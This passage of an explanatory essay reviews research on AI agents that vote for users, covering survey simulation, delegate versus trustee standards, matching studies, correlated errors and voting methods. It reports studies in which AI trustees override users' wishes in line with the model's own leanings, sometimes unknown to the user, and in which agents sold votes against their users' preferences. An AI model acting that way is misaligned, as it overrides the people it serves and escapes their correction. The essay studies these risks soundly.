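| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Real people | 0.78 | 0.89 |

The comparison with people slightly favours the models, because people have time to change their minds between surveys, while a model receives the identical prompt again. The similarity score also compares properties of whole sets of answers, such as their spread and how they relate to one another, rather than checking each person's answers. Nearly all of the gap between GPT-5.4 and the best model came from one component of the score, because GPT-5.4 greatly exaggerated how closely employees' attitudes to change, engagement and performance were related.

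The way researchers calculate repeatability helps to explain how a model can score so well:

repeatability = variation between people ÷ (variation between people + variation between one person's repeated answers)

A model that always gives managers a 4 for engagement and everyone else a 3 scores a perfect 1 for consistency, because its answers differ between people but never vary for the same person. It may even get the average difference between the two groups right, but it will consistently overestimate the engagement of bored managers and underestimate that of enthusiastic junior employees.

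Forcing a model to be more consistent can make its answers less realistic. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, simulated American survey respondents from their demographics, party and ideology. The simulated people's views on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and GPT-6.1 Sol had the highest ratio. Common remedies, such as telling the model that real people hold mixed views, reduced the correlations mainly by making the answers more random.

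When the researchers then made simulated respondents based on Qwen3.8-27B answer about as consistently as real people do, the error in the correlations rose from 1.46–1.87 to 2.24–2.54. Two samples of real people differ by 1.10 on the same measure. Without the randomness, the simulated respondents again followed their party's line too closely.

Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person some stable views that depart from the party line on particular issues. They drew these views at random, which works for simulating a public, where only the mixture of people has to be right, but wouldn't help an agent acting for Nora. If she disagrees with her party about housing, a persona that reliably disagrees with it about taxes is no more like her than one that always follows the party line.

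## How well agents vote as their users would

The most direct test is to compare an agent's votes with its user's, since an agent that always gives the same answer may still be wrong. Few researchers have done this with real people, and one of the most detailed attempts involved a single class of students. Testers also have to decide which vote is correct before they count matches.

### The delegate and the trustee

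Suppose Nora would vote no on the housing measure because she doesn't want to lose her parking space, but her assistant has good evidence that the measure would leave her better off. The assistant should vote no, as she would, under the delegate standard, but yes under the trustee standard.

The classic argument for the trustee comes from Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgment and "betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". A representative who has studied a question may see consequences that voters have missed, and he wastes that knowledge if he only repeats their views. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Burke with James Madison, who conceded that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm".

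Madison's warning supports the delegate's reply that a representative who is free to overrule voters may misuse that freedom. Voters also know things about their own lives and values that a representative doesn't. This reply is stronger against an AI agent than it was against Burke. Bristol's voters could hear Burke's reasons and replace him at the next election, whereas Nora may never learn that her agent overruled her. If millions of agents run on the same model, they may also overrule their users in the same direction.

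A match rate can test only the delegate standard. If a trustee votes against Nora's wishes, it may have served her well or badly, and testers have no correct answer to compare its vote with. Some developers aim for something in between, the vote Nora would cast if she had read the proposal carefully. Testers could check this by giving people time to read the proposal before they vote, but a quick survey answer would be a poor substitute for that considered vote.

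### Simulated votes under both standards

Fulay and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans, and four models then voted on policies for each of them. As a delegate, a model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how well a yes and a no would serve the person. In one version it gave each vote a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the scores:

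value of a vote = *u*₀ + α*u*₁ + α²*u*₂ + α³*u*₃ + α⁴*u*₄ + α⁵*u*₅

Here *u*₀ is the score for the first five years, *u*₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Suppose a model expects the housing measure to bring Nora noise and parking trouble at first and lower rents later:

| | Scores for the six periods | Value if α = 0.5 | Value if α = 1 |
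|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40, 50, 60, 65, 70, 70 | 95 | 355 |
| No | 60, 55, 50, 50, 50, 50 | 111 | 315 |

Her trustee would vote no in the first case and yes in the second. The developer chooses α and the model produces the scores, so both can determine her vote without her input.

To see how far the models' own leanings affected the votes, the researchers also asked each model for its position without describing a voter. They then measured how often its votes for the imaginary people matched that position on contested policies, such as immigration and the minimum wage:

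| Votes | Matched the model's position as delegate | Matched it as long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| By Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| By Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| By GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| By GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 73% |
| For Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| For independents | 78% | 81% |
| For Democrats | 92% | 86% |

The models' own positions tended to be liberal, so the trustees changed far more votes on behalf of Republicans than on behalf of Democrats. They also changed more votes for people earning under $50,000 (from 54% agreement to 76%) than for those earning over $100,000 (from 73% to 78%). Averaged across the models, support for increasing immigration was 59% among delegates and 92% among trustees.

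The trustees seemed to have an advantage on five topics where experts largely agree, including vaccination and climate change. For example, support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But every model's own position matched the experts' on these topics, so a trustee that followed its own opinion would have shifted the same way. To show that trustees exercise good judgment, a study would need topics on which the model's own position is wrong.

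Because the voters were imaginary, nobody could check whether the delegates predicted them correctly or whether the trustees served them well. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026. A proposal's wording can also influence how an agent votes, as it did with GPT-4o-mini on tariffs and genetically modified food.

### A class that trained its own agents

Hall, Fleming and Mayhew (2026), in *Training AI to Govern for Us*, describe a test with the thirty undergraduates in a Stanford class. The students first voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. In class, each student then trained an agent by talking to it about how they would vote and why. The system saved the student's answers from that conversation in a file and put the whole file into the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, with no fine-tuning.

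The agents then voted on the ten original proposals. They matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, and two agents matched all ten votes.

The students whose agents got the two perfect scores had trained them in very different ways. One first wrote a paragraph on the issues she cared about most, including labour, gender and inequality, and then answered the agent's questions one at a time. After about twenty, she noticed that the questions kept returning to subjects from her paragraph. She asked instead for ten rapid questions that the agent predicted she would find hard, and these moved on to gun control and health care.

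The other student answered only a handful of questions. He told Claude to ask about his values in general and to challenge his replies, so that he had to defend them. Claude occasionally summarised what it had learned, and he responded.

Other students tried methods whose scores Hall and colleagues do not report:

- One gave just five answers, but each was a set of rules. On emissions, he explained which evidence the agent should use and which exceptions to make. He said the same rules covered pollution and deforestation but not ESG (environmental, social and governance) proposals.
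- Another let Claude choose the questions. After ten, he asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on subjects they hadn't discussed. It had worked out that he wanted companies to be transparent but did not want to restrict them, a principle he had never stated.
- A third had Claude read the newsletters she followed and write a "constitution" from them. This saved her from answering questions but assumed that she agreed with what she read.

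The question about assumptions is useful whatever its effect on accuracy, because it lets a user correct a wrong inference before the agent votes based on it. Nora, for example, could learn that her assistant took the child's bicycle as evidence that she was a parent.

### What two perfect scores can show

Hall and colleagues note that if the agents had been flipping coins, the chance of two perfect scores would have been about 1 in 4,600. A coin-flipping agent gets all ten votes right with a probability of 1 in 1,024 (0.5¹⁰). For *n* agents that each have a probability *p* of a perfect score, the chance of at least two is

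1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ − *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹

The published figure fits 22 agents, so some of the thirty may not have taken the test. The result depends much more on how accurate the agents were:

| Assumption | Chance of at least two perfect scores |
|---|---|
| 22 agents flip coins | 1 in 4,599 |
| 30 agents flip coins | 1 in 2,455 |
| 30 agents are each 62% accurate | 2.6% |
| 15 agents are 74% accurate and 15 are 50% accurate | 17% |

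The 62% average already makes coin flips unlikely, so ruling them out adds little. The 2.6% is some evidence that the agents were not all equally accurate, but it does not show why they might differ. In the last row, the average is still 62%, and two perfect scores are not very surprising.

Some students may have been easier to predict. If a student's views were already close to Claude's usual leanings, almost any training might have produced a high score. The researchers also singled out the two methods after seeing the results. Because thirty students were improvising, whatever the top scorer did would have looked like a good idea, even if it hadn't helped.

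Hall and colleagues say they need to repeat the test. A better version would have each student train two agents by different methods, in random order, and score both on many more new votes. Asking hard questions and debating the answers are reasonable ideas, but the class did not show that either works.

The average of 62% is also hard to judge without a baseline. Claude might have matched many of the students' votes without any information about them, as it matched many choices in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. An agent that always voted with the class majority might also have matched many of them.

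### Higher scores on other tests

Other studies report higher figures on easier or different questions. *Agora* (2026) describes a tool on which people practise writing policies that others would support. A language model predicted the views of people who had been interviewed, matching 82% of their earlier votes on whether to set a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour and whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. With only two policies, the significance of this figure depends heavily on how evenly people were divided. If 82% of the votes on each policy had gone to the majority side, a system that always predicted the majority would have scored just as well.

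*DAO-AI* (2025) tested an agent on 3,382 proposals in decentralised autonomous organisations, online groups whose members vote with digital tokens. The agent's choices matched the final outcome 92.5% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. This measures how well the agent predicted the majority, so an agent that faithfully represented a member who usually dissents would get a low score.

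One of the earliest tests on individual policy choices comes from Brazil. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from a set of 67 in the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero first published the work with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo as *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024), and also reports it in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026).

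The researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices and demographic details of half the volunteers, then used them to predict the choices of the other half. Llama 2 was the most accurate, at 76.7%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon scored between 69% and 71%.

The researchers compared the language models with a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing people always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted between 65% and 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. The models had therefore learned something beyond party loyalty.

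The fine-tuned models may still not have learned individual preferences. In the test of individual choices, they received a new volunteer's age, education, politics and other background facts, but none of that person's own choices. The fine-tuning data also included which of the 67 proposals other volunteers liked, so a model could do well by predicting that people would choose the more popular proposal. The bundle rule doesn't test for that. The item mean, here the share of comparisons each proposal won, would have been a harder baseline.

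All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and did better for people with a college education than for people without one. The researchers had trained the models on equal numbers from each group for these comparisons, so an excess of liberals among the volunteers can't fully explain the political gap. Differences by sex varied between models, and three models were slightly more accurate for younger people. Some models chose the same proposal less than 70% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

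The models are several generations old, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current assistants, but the difference between groups is worth testing for in any newer system.

### Representatives for small shareholders

In *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) propose trying such agents in company votes. Many people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf without knowing much about their views. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Investors must also accept a policy as a whole, even if, for instance, they support climate proposals in general but not in the industry they work in.

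Under the proposal, an AI representative would learn each investor's views and estimate the probability that she would support a given resolution. The fund would then weight the estimates by how much money each person had invested:

estimated support = sum of (share of the fund × probability of a yes)

If one investor owned 70% of a fund and had a 90% chance of voting yes, and another owned the other 30% and had a 20% chance, estimated support weighted by ownership would be 69%. The fund could split its votes in that proportion or cast them all for the majority position.

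The representative would report each vote to the investor with its reasons, and she could correct it. Over time, it might also predict how she would vote if she had studied the resolution properly. This is still a proposal, and a trial would have to measure, among other things, how faithfully the representative votes on her behalf.

Its best argument is that most small investors don't vote at all, so even an imperfect agent could be better than a fund manager who knows nothing about them. But a manager who usually votes for the popular option might match an investor's views more often than a poor agent would, so a trial should score both against the investor's own votes. It should also check whether the agent's reports make investors pay more or less attention, since either is plausible.

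### Agents that deliberate for absent users

On Habermolt, agents write opinions and rank statements for absent users. Each agent looks for open debates on a schedule its user sets, and joins those where it judges its memory of the user to be sufficient. It may also draft a statement that others could agree on. The platform then chooses a winning statement from the agents' rankings.

*Habermolt* measures how similar the agents' opinions in a debate were to one another, but not how often they matched the users' opinions. On its similarity scale, 1 means that two texts have essentially the same meaning. Opinions that agents wrote from memory averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview with the user on the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same four words.

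Longer memories did not make the opinions more distinctive, and agents that users ran on other systems were just as alike. The models probably filled gaps in their information about users with their own usual answers. The evidence isn't conclusive, because only 33 opinions followed an interview and the people who chose to be interviewed may have had more unusual views.

Interviews also have a drawback, because the agent could accurately record a view that its own question had produced. In *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, Low and Duys (2026), two of the platform's developers, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent may lean towards the ban when asked about children's mental health, but against it when asked whether the state should control what teenagers do online.

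Habermolt relies on users to catch such errors. They can edit anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform had ever revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Low and Duys suspect that people don't bother to check when the result doesn't affect their lives. Correcting an agent's memory also doesn't change the opinions it has already given in similar debates.

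Unlike a simple vote, deliberation also raises the question of whether an agent should change its position when it hears a good argument. The argument might have changed the user's mind, but only the agent hears it. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) asked people whose agents had spoken for them whether an agent should defend their opinions or adapt them as new information came up. An agent can't really deliberate if it never adapts, but adapting may leave it with a view its user doesn't share.

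### Advice on how to vote

Voting agents differ from voting advice applications such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which ask users for their positions on a list of issues and show which parties are closest. These applications don't try to predict how the user will vote, and the user still fills in the ballot.

*Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* (Atkinson and Saproza, 2026) tested whether a language model could advise people on how to vote. The study used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 election. Gemini 3 Flash received each person's positions on taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, and how important each issue was to them. It then recommended a party for them to vote for.

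The researchers compared its advice with a formula based on experts' ratings of the parties:

closeness = −sum of (importance × distance between voter and party)

Each voter's position on an issue ranged from 1 to 11, and the issue's importance from 1 to 5. If a voter stood 2 points from a party on an issue of importance 5, that issue would lower the party's score by 10. A party that agreed perfectly with the voter on every issue would score 0.

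Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of voters, but it chose the party they had actually voted for only a little over a third of the time. Its recommendations would therefore look fairly good as advice but very poor as votes cast under the delegate standard. This isn't a fair test of Gemini as a voting agent, because the researchers deliberately left out details such as party loyalty. People also choose parties for their leaders, their record in government and many issues beyond these three.

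For just over half of the voters, Gemini recommended a party closer to their stated positions than the one they had chosen, and for about 12% it recommended one further away. The gains were largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education, who may be less familiar with where the parties stand.

However, Gemini's mistakes affected some parties more than others. It recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% for the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to less than 2%, compared with 5%. It also rarely recommended BSW, another smaller party. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with other parties on the right.

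Atkinson and Saproza cannot say why. The AfD may appear more often in the training data, or Gemini may place the parties differently from the experts. Users can compare such advice with other sources before they vote, but they would lose that chance if an agent with the same leaning voted for them.

### What a yes-or-no record leaves out

An agent could predict every one of Nora's votes and still represent her badly in a negotiation. Suppose a city council is considering the housing measure and a new library, and that Nora and her neighbour Paul rate how much each would help or harm them:

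| | Housing measure | Library | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | −2 | +9 | +7 |
| Paul | +8 | −1 | +7 |

If Nora and Paul both sat on the council, each could support the other's favourite project and both would gain. But their voting records show only that Nora opposes the housing project and supports the library, while Paul does the opposite. Nora's agent would not know that she would gladly give up the housing vote to get the library. If she cared much more about housing than the library, the same trade would leave her far worse off, but her voting record would be the same.

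Hall and colleagues ran into this problem when they put their students' agents into a simulated legislature. The agents voted on the three proposals that had divided the class most. Each agent had 100 tokens to buy other agents' votes, and the software enforced every deal. Students could read their agent's reasoning but could not change its decisions.

One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the two he cared about more. The student thought this was what he would have wanted, though Hall and colleagues say it may have been luck. Another agent voted against all of its student's preferences without giving a clear reason. A third switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. That student suspected she had told the agent what she believed but not how strongly.

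Many agents also paid others that were already voting their way, which gained them nothing. This was a single run with tokens that had no value outside the game, so it is weak evidence about how agents would bargain over something real. Still, the agents sold their votes as soon as the rules allowed it, which casts some doubt on the claim in the proposal for shareholder representatives that AI representatives would be incorruptible.

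Citizens don't trade votes on a secret ballot, so Nora's agent would not need to bargain over the housing measure. Knowing how strongly she felt would still help, because a wrong vote matters less to her on an issue she barely cares about than on one that affects her own street.

A yes-or-no record also doesn't show which issues a person has no view on. If a student was undecided on three of the ten proposals and picked answers at random, an agent that predicted the other seven votes perfectly would still get only 8.5 right on average, and the other 1.5 would be counted as its mistakes.

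Hall and colleagues found that they were often unsure what they themselves thought. Sometimes Claude suggested a principle that felt right once they saw it written down, and at other times they felt Claude was doing their thinking for them. In such cases, an agent following the delegate standard has no view to copy. If Nora has no view on the housing measure, her agent has to leave the question blank, ask her to think about it, or act as a trustee whether or not she wanted one.

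## How individual errors change a vote's result

If Nora's agent gets her vote wrong, it takes one vote from her side and gives it to the other. A single mistake rarely changes the result. But if most of her city votes through agents, the result depends on how many errors turn a no into a yes and how many turn a yes into a no, so two systems with almost the same accuracy can produce opposite results.

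### From accuracy to the count

Let *p* be the share of voters who truly support a measure, *a* the agents' error rate among supporters and *b* their error rate among opponents. The agents record a yes for each supporter they predict correctly and each opponent they get wrong:

recorded yes share = *p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*b*

Suppose 48% of voters in Nora's city support the housing measure, so it ought to fail. If agents vote for everyone, the result depends on the two error rates:

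| Errors among supporters | Errors among opponents | Accuracy | Recorded yes share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 85% | 48.6% | Fails |
| 10% | 20% | 84.8% | 53.6% | Passes |
| 20% | 10% | 85.2% | 43.6% | Fails |

In the first row, the yes side wrongly loses 7.2% of all votes and wrongly gains 7.8%, so the errors almost cancel. Equal error rates move the recorded share towards 50%, and can move it past 50% only if the agents are wrong more than half the time. In the second row, the yes side loses 4.8% and gains 10.4%, so a measure that most voters oppose passes. In the third row, the result is right but the margin triples, from 4 points to almost 13.

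An accuracy figure only limits how wrong the count can be. If 85% of individual votes are predicted correctly, the yes share could be off by as much as 15 points if every error favoured the same side. The predicted result is certain to be right only if the winning side's true support is above 65%.

With the error rates in the second row, the measure would wrongly pass once about 36% of voters used agents, assuming those voters held the same mix of views as everyone else.

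A pollster who knew both error rates could calculate the true share from the recorded one: (0.536 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.20) = 0.48. An election official could hardly make the same correction, because she would have to overrule the counted ballots without knowing which were wrong.

### Good guesses that add up to a wrong total

Agents can make unequal errors even if their model has no political leaning. Suppose they know only which side of the river each user lives on. The north side has 60% of the voters, and 55% of them support the measure. On the south side 37.5% do, so support across the city is 48%. To be right as often as possible, each agent casts the vote its user is more likely to favour, which is yes in the north and no in the south. The recorded yes share is then 60%.

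Adding up the probabilities would give the correct 48%, but each agent has to vote either yes or no. The agents could instead vote at random, with a 55% chance of a yes for each northern user. In a large city the total would then be about right, but the average user's chance of a correct vote would fall from 58% to 52%. Few people would want their agent to represent them less accurately in order to make the total right. Knowing more about each user reduces this conflict, because fewer predictions are then close to 50%.

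### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Errors are independent if getting Nora's vote wrong makes the agents no more likely to get Paul's wrong. With independent errors at a rate of 15% on both sides, the recorded yes share would average 48.6% and vary around that by chance. The typical size of the variation is √(0.15 × 0.85 / *N*), where *N* is the number of voters:

| Voters | Typical variation | Chance that the measure wrongly passes |
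|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | About 30% |
| 10,000 | 0.36 points | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | Practically zero |

Random errors could therefore decide a vote in a small residents' association but not in a large city. Unequal error rates, however, matter at any size, and the 5.6-point shift in the earlier example would be the same with a million voters as with a hundred.

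Individual errors can cancel out in large groups. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that if voters judge a question of fact independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* also describes later theorems in which even very large groups can still be wrong.

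Agents that run on the same model are unlikely to make independent errors. If the model misunderstands the wording of a measure, or favours whichever option comes first on the ballot, it can move thousands of votes in the same direction. The standard formula for the number of independent errors that would vary as much is

effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two users' errors. As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. With a correlation of only 0.01, the errors of a million agents would vary as much as those of 100 independent ones, which brings the typical variation back up to 3.6 points.

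*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher correlation, 0.70, between the errors of agents that bet on the answers to factual questions. The agents all ran on Llama 3.1 8B. With errors this correlated, ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and increasing their number from 5 to 40 did not make the market more accurate.

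Voting agents' errors should be less correlated than this, because each agent starts from a different user's record. Their errors can also cancel in a way that errors about facts can't, since a mistake about a supporter and a mistake about an opponent move the count in opposite directions. But even a correlation much weaker than 0.70 could swing a close vote.

Using several companies' models would help only partly. When Begin and colleagues compared agents from different model families, the correlation was still 0.40. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's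 Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for every model, as Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. That affects the explanation for the shared errors more than their effect on the vote count. If every model mispredicts homeowners who want more housing, the yes side loses their votes whether the models learned the error from the same data or those voters are hard to predict.

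Developers can make some shared errors cancel out. For example, if a model tends to choose the first option, they can show "yes" first to a randomly chosen half of the agents and "no" first to the rest. Changing the order won't cancel errors caused by a false belief about what the measure does.

### Group errors in American elections

In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) looked for errors that push a whole group's vote in one direction. They used survey answers from people who had voted for one of the two main candidates in the 2012, 2016 or 2020 US presidential election, with 1,978 to 5,141 people per election. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B predicted each person's vote from a six-line profile of their race, gender, age, education, ideology and attention to politics.

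The researchers then calculated each group's *misrepresentation error*:

misrepresentation error = |predicted vote share − reported vote share|

In 2020, Claude predicted 84.8% of individual votes correctly and Llama 85.8%. Their errors in the overall Democratic share were only 3.1 and 1.4 points. But Claude's errors for some large groups were much bigger. In the next table, a minus sign means that Claude predicted too few Democratic votes:

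| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | −8.5 points | −9.4 points | −10.6 points |
| Women | +3.3 points | +8.6 points | +3.5 points |
| High school education or less | −4.7 points | −7.6 points | −10.8 points |

The errors for men and women partly cancelled, so the overall error was small. But they made the gender gap look about three times as large as it was. In 2020, the real gap was between 5 and 6 points, and Claude predicted about 20. Llama also predicted too few Democratic votes among men and less educated voters in every election.

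Errors for racial groups were less consistent. The largest in 2020 was for Native American voters, whose Democratic share both models overestimated by about 13.5 points. That group had only 89 people, so a single vote changed its share by more than a point. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero, so some overestimate is likely, but its size is uncertain. Claude's errors also looked larger when the researchers divided racial groups by gender. For 2020, randomly shuffling the gender labels produced errors at least as large, so the small size of the subgroups could explain the increase.

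These results come from models given six facts about each person, not from voting agents that users have trained themselves. The profiles left out party identification, and including it would have made the task much easier. An agent that had interviewed Nora about housing would need to rely less on her gender or education. But in Park and colleagues' study, fuller records narrowed only some of the gaps between groups, so a company would still have to check whether its own agents' errors favoured one side within any group.

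### Attempts to correct the errors

Asking Claude five times and taking the majority answer left its accuracy at 85%, because it gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of voters. If its errors had been independent on each attempt, the majority answer would have been right about 97% of the time. Repetition mostly reproduced the same mistakes, as with the consistent but inaccurate survey simulations.

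Qi and colleagues also tested an instruction not to under-represent the preferences of the voter's racial or ethnic community. In 2020, this raised Claude's error for Native American voters from 12.4 to 25.8 points, while overall accuracy rose slightly, from 84.7% to 85.0%. (This test used a single answer per voter, so the starting figure differs from the earlier one.) The instruction is based on the assumption that people of the same race share a voting preference, so it may have encouraged the stereotype it was meant to prevent.

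A more detailed version of the instruction reduced some of Llama's errors in 2012 and 2016. Llama had predicted too few Democratic votes overall in those years, and the new version helped mainly by moving every group towards the Democrats. Directly changing Llama's internal calculations also moved almost all the affected votes towards the Democrats, and roughly doubled the largest gender error in 2020.

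Removing facts from the profile had clearer effects:

| Fact removed | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Largest gender error fell from 10.7 to 6.2 points | Fell from 4.9 to 3.8 points |
| Education | Largest education error fell from 10.9 to 3.9 points | No significant change |
| Race | Average racial error rose from 4.3 to 6.1 points | Rose from 4.9 to 6.9 points |

When the profile gave only a person's gender, Claude always chose one candidate for men and the other for women. It treated a weak clue as decisive, so it did better without it. Race was much more informative. When the profile left out race, Claude's estimate of the Democratic share among Black voters went from nearly correct to 18.5 points too low.

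Hiding sensitive facts from a model can make its predictions either more or less fair. Accuracy changed by about one percentage point at most, so measuring it would reveal almost nothing about the change in fairness. To detect that change, developers would have to test the profile with and without each fact and compare the predicted vote shares with real ones for every group.

### Voting methods that absorb errors

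Individual errors change the result much less under some ways of counting votes than they do in a yes-or-no ballot. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) studied a 2023 vote in Aarau, Switzerland, on how to spend part of the city's budget. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three of 33 projects. Six language models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1, filled in ballots for 505 of these voters, using survey answers about their background, politics and favourite kinds of project.

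The models reproduced fewer than 6% of people's preferences between pairs of projects. Yet under two counting methods designed to share the budget fairly between voters, the winners from the models' ballots were about 70% consistent with those from the real ballots, on a similar measure.

One of the two methods, *equal shares*, divides the budget equally among the voters, who can fund only projects they voted for. Suppose 100 voters have $100,000 to spend, or $1,000 each. If 30 of them vote for a $10,000 playground, it costs them $333 each. If their agents' errors removed half of those votes, the remaining 15 voters could still fund it for $667 each, provided they hadn't spent the money on other projects. The more common method funds the most popular project that fits the budget, then the next, and so on, so a few wrong votes can stop a project near the cut-off from being funded.

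Majumdar and colleagues found that consistency was 31.6% higher with the fairer voting methods than with the common one. Equal shares, one of the fairer methods, usually funds more projects, which makes the winners more likely to match. When they compared equal numbers of winners, the advantage fell to 22.8%.

A voting method can tolerate errors partly because its results depend little on individual ballots. In Aarau, 84% of the winners under the method of equal shares would still have won if 80% of voters had abstained. A result that changes so little when most ballots are missing will also change little when agents fill them in badly, so a stable result is weak evidence that the agents represented their users well.

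A similar result holds for some votes in which people rank several options. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. *Statistical Foundations of Virtual Democracy*, by Kahng, Lee and colleagues, proves that this method is robust to errors in a system's estimates of people's rankings. It also proves that a large family of methods based on majority comparisons between pairs of options is not robust in the same way.

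None of this would protect the vote on Nora's housing measure. With only two options, the Borda count is the same as a simple majority, and only one option can win. The findings from Aarau apply to votes with many options and several winners, where errors are spread across the options. Qi and colleagues' findings apply when errors push a group's votes in one direction. Even the method of equal shares could give the wrong result if a model consistently gave too many votes to one type of project, such as sports.

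### Voting for people who stay at home

Agents could also fill in votes for people who don't take part. Majumdar and colleagues tested this with 252 Aarau voters who had completed surveys before and after the vote. They identified 126 with low political engagement, removed ballots from this group and replaced some of them with predictions. They then measured how much of the damage to the result the predictions repaired:

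recovery = (consistency with predictions − consistency without) / (1 − consistency without)

For example, if missing ballots reduced consistency with the full result to 80% and predictions raised it to 90%, the recovery would be 50%. Under equal shares, predictions for 94 of the 126 voters recovered up to 50% more than predictions for randomly chosen voters did.

However, all 252 people had voted, so the researchers could compare the predictions with real ballots. People who complete a ballot and two surveys may differ from those who actually abstain.

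When turnout is low, predicted votes can outnumber real ones. Suppose 40% of Nora's city votes on the housing measure and a model fills in the rest. Support is 48% among both voters and abstainers, and the model's error rates are again 10% for supporters and 20% for opponents. The combined yes share is

0.4 × 48% + 0.6 × 53.6% = 51.4%

The measure passes, even though most of the people who voted and most of those who didn't are against it.

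Leaving abstainers out can also produce a result that most residents oppose. If 60% of residents abstained, and 55% of abstainers but only 48% of voters supported the measure, it would fail despite 52.2% support overall. Filling in the missing votes with a model's predictions brings the count closer to residents' actual support only if the model's error in the abstainers' yes share is smaller than the real difference between abstainers and voters, which is 7 points here. City officials would find this hard to check because they have no ballots from abstainers, many of whom may also ignore surveys.

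Some people also abstain on purpose. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) notes that they may have legitimate reasons and that abstaining can send a powerful message. Majumdar and colleagues argue for AI votes only for people who want to take part but face barriers such as poor digital skills. If a referendum needs a minimum turnout to be valid, opponents may stay at home to defeat it. A model that filled in their ballots could help the measure pass by raising turnout, even if it correctly voted no.

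## What evidence would justify letting an agent vote

An agent that predicts most of its users' votes correctly can still cause the wrong result in a close vote, so high average accuracy is a weak reason for Nora to let her agent vote on the housing measure. She needs evidence about her own agent, and someone who distrusts such agents should be able to check that evidence.

### A test a sceptic could accept

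The test compares the agent's votes with Nora's on measures that neither has seen before. It could run as follows:

1. Nora chooses the delegate or the trustee standard before the test starts. Fulay and colleagues found that the choice changed many votes, so an agent that could pick its standard afterwards would have an excuse for almost any mismatch. The remaining steps assume she wants a delegate.
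2. Someone independent of the agent's developer draws measures at random from recent ballots in other cities, keeping only those that divided voters fairly evenly.
3. Nora reads each measure, with the main arguments on both sides, and votes. She has not seen the agent's vote, and the agent has no access to hers.
4. The agent votes on the same measures and gives its confidence in each vote.
5. The agent votes again on reworded versions that mean the same thing.
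6. A few weeks later, Nora votes on the measures again without looking at her earlier votes.
7. The tester publishes all the results, including how many errors turned a no into a yes and how many did the reverse. If many users took the test, the tester also reports this for each group.

The order of steps 3 and 4 matters because a well-argued recommendation might change Nora's mind. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) proposes a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent passes if its user can't tell its choices from the ones she would have made herself. If Nora saw the agent's vote and reasons first, she might sincerely accept either a yes or a no as her own.

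Her second vote shows how much of the mismatch comes from her own inconsistency. Such inconsistency can be substantial even on grave matters. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients unpredictably changed their preferences about end-of-life care.

Suppose the test uses 60 measures and produces these imaginary results:

| Source of the prediction | Matches with Nora's first vote |
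|---|---|
| Nora herself, a month later | 51 |
| Her agent | 48 |
| Her sister | 43 |
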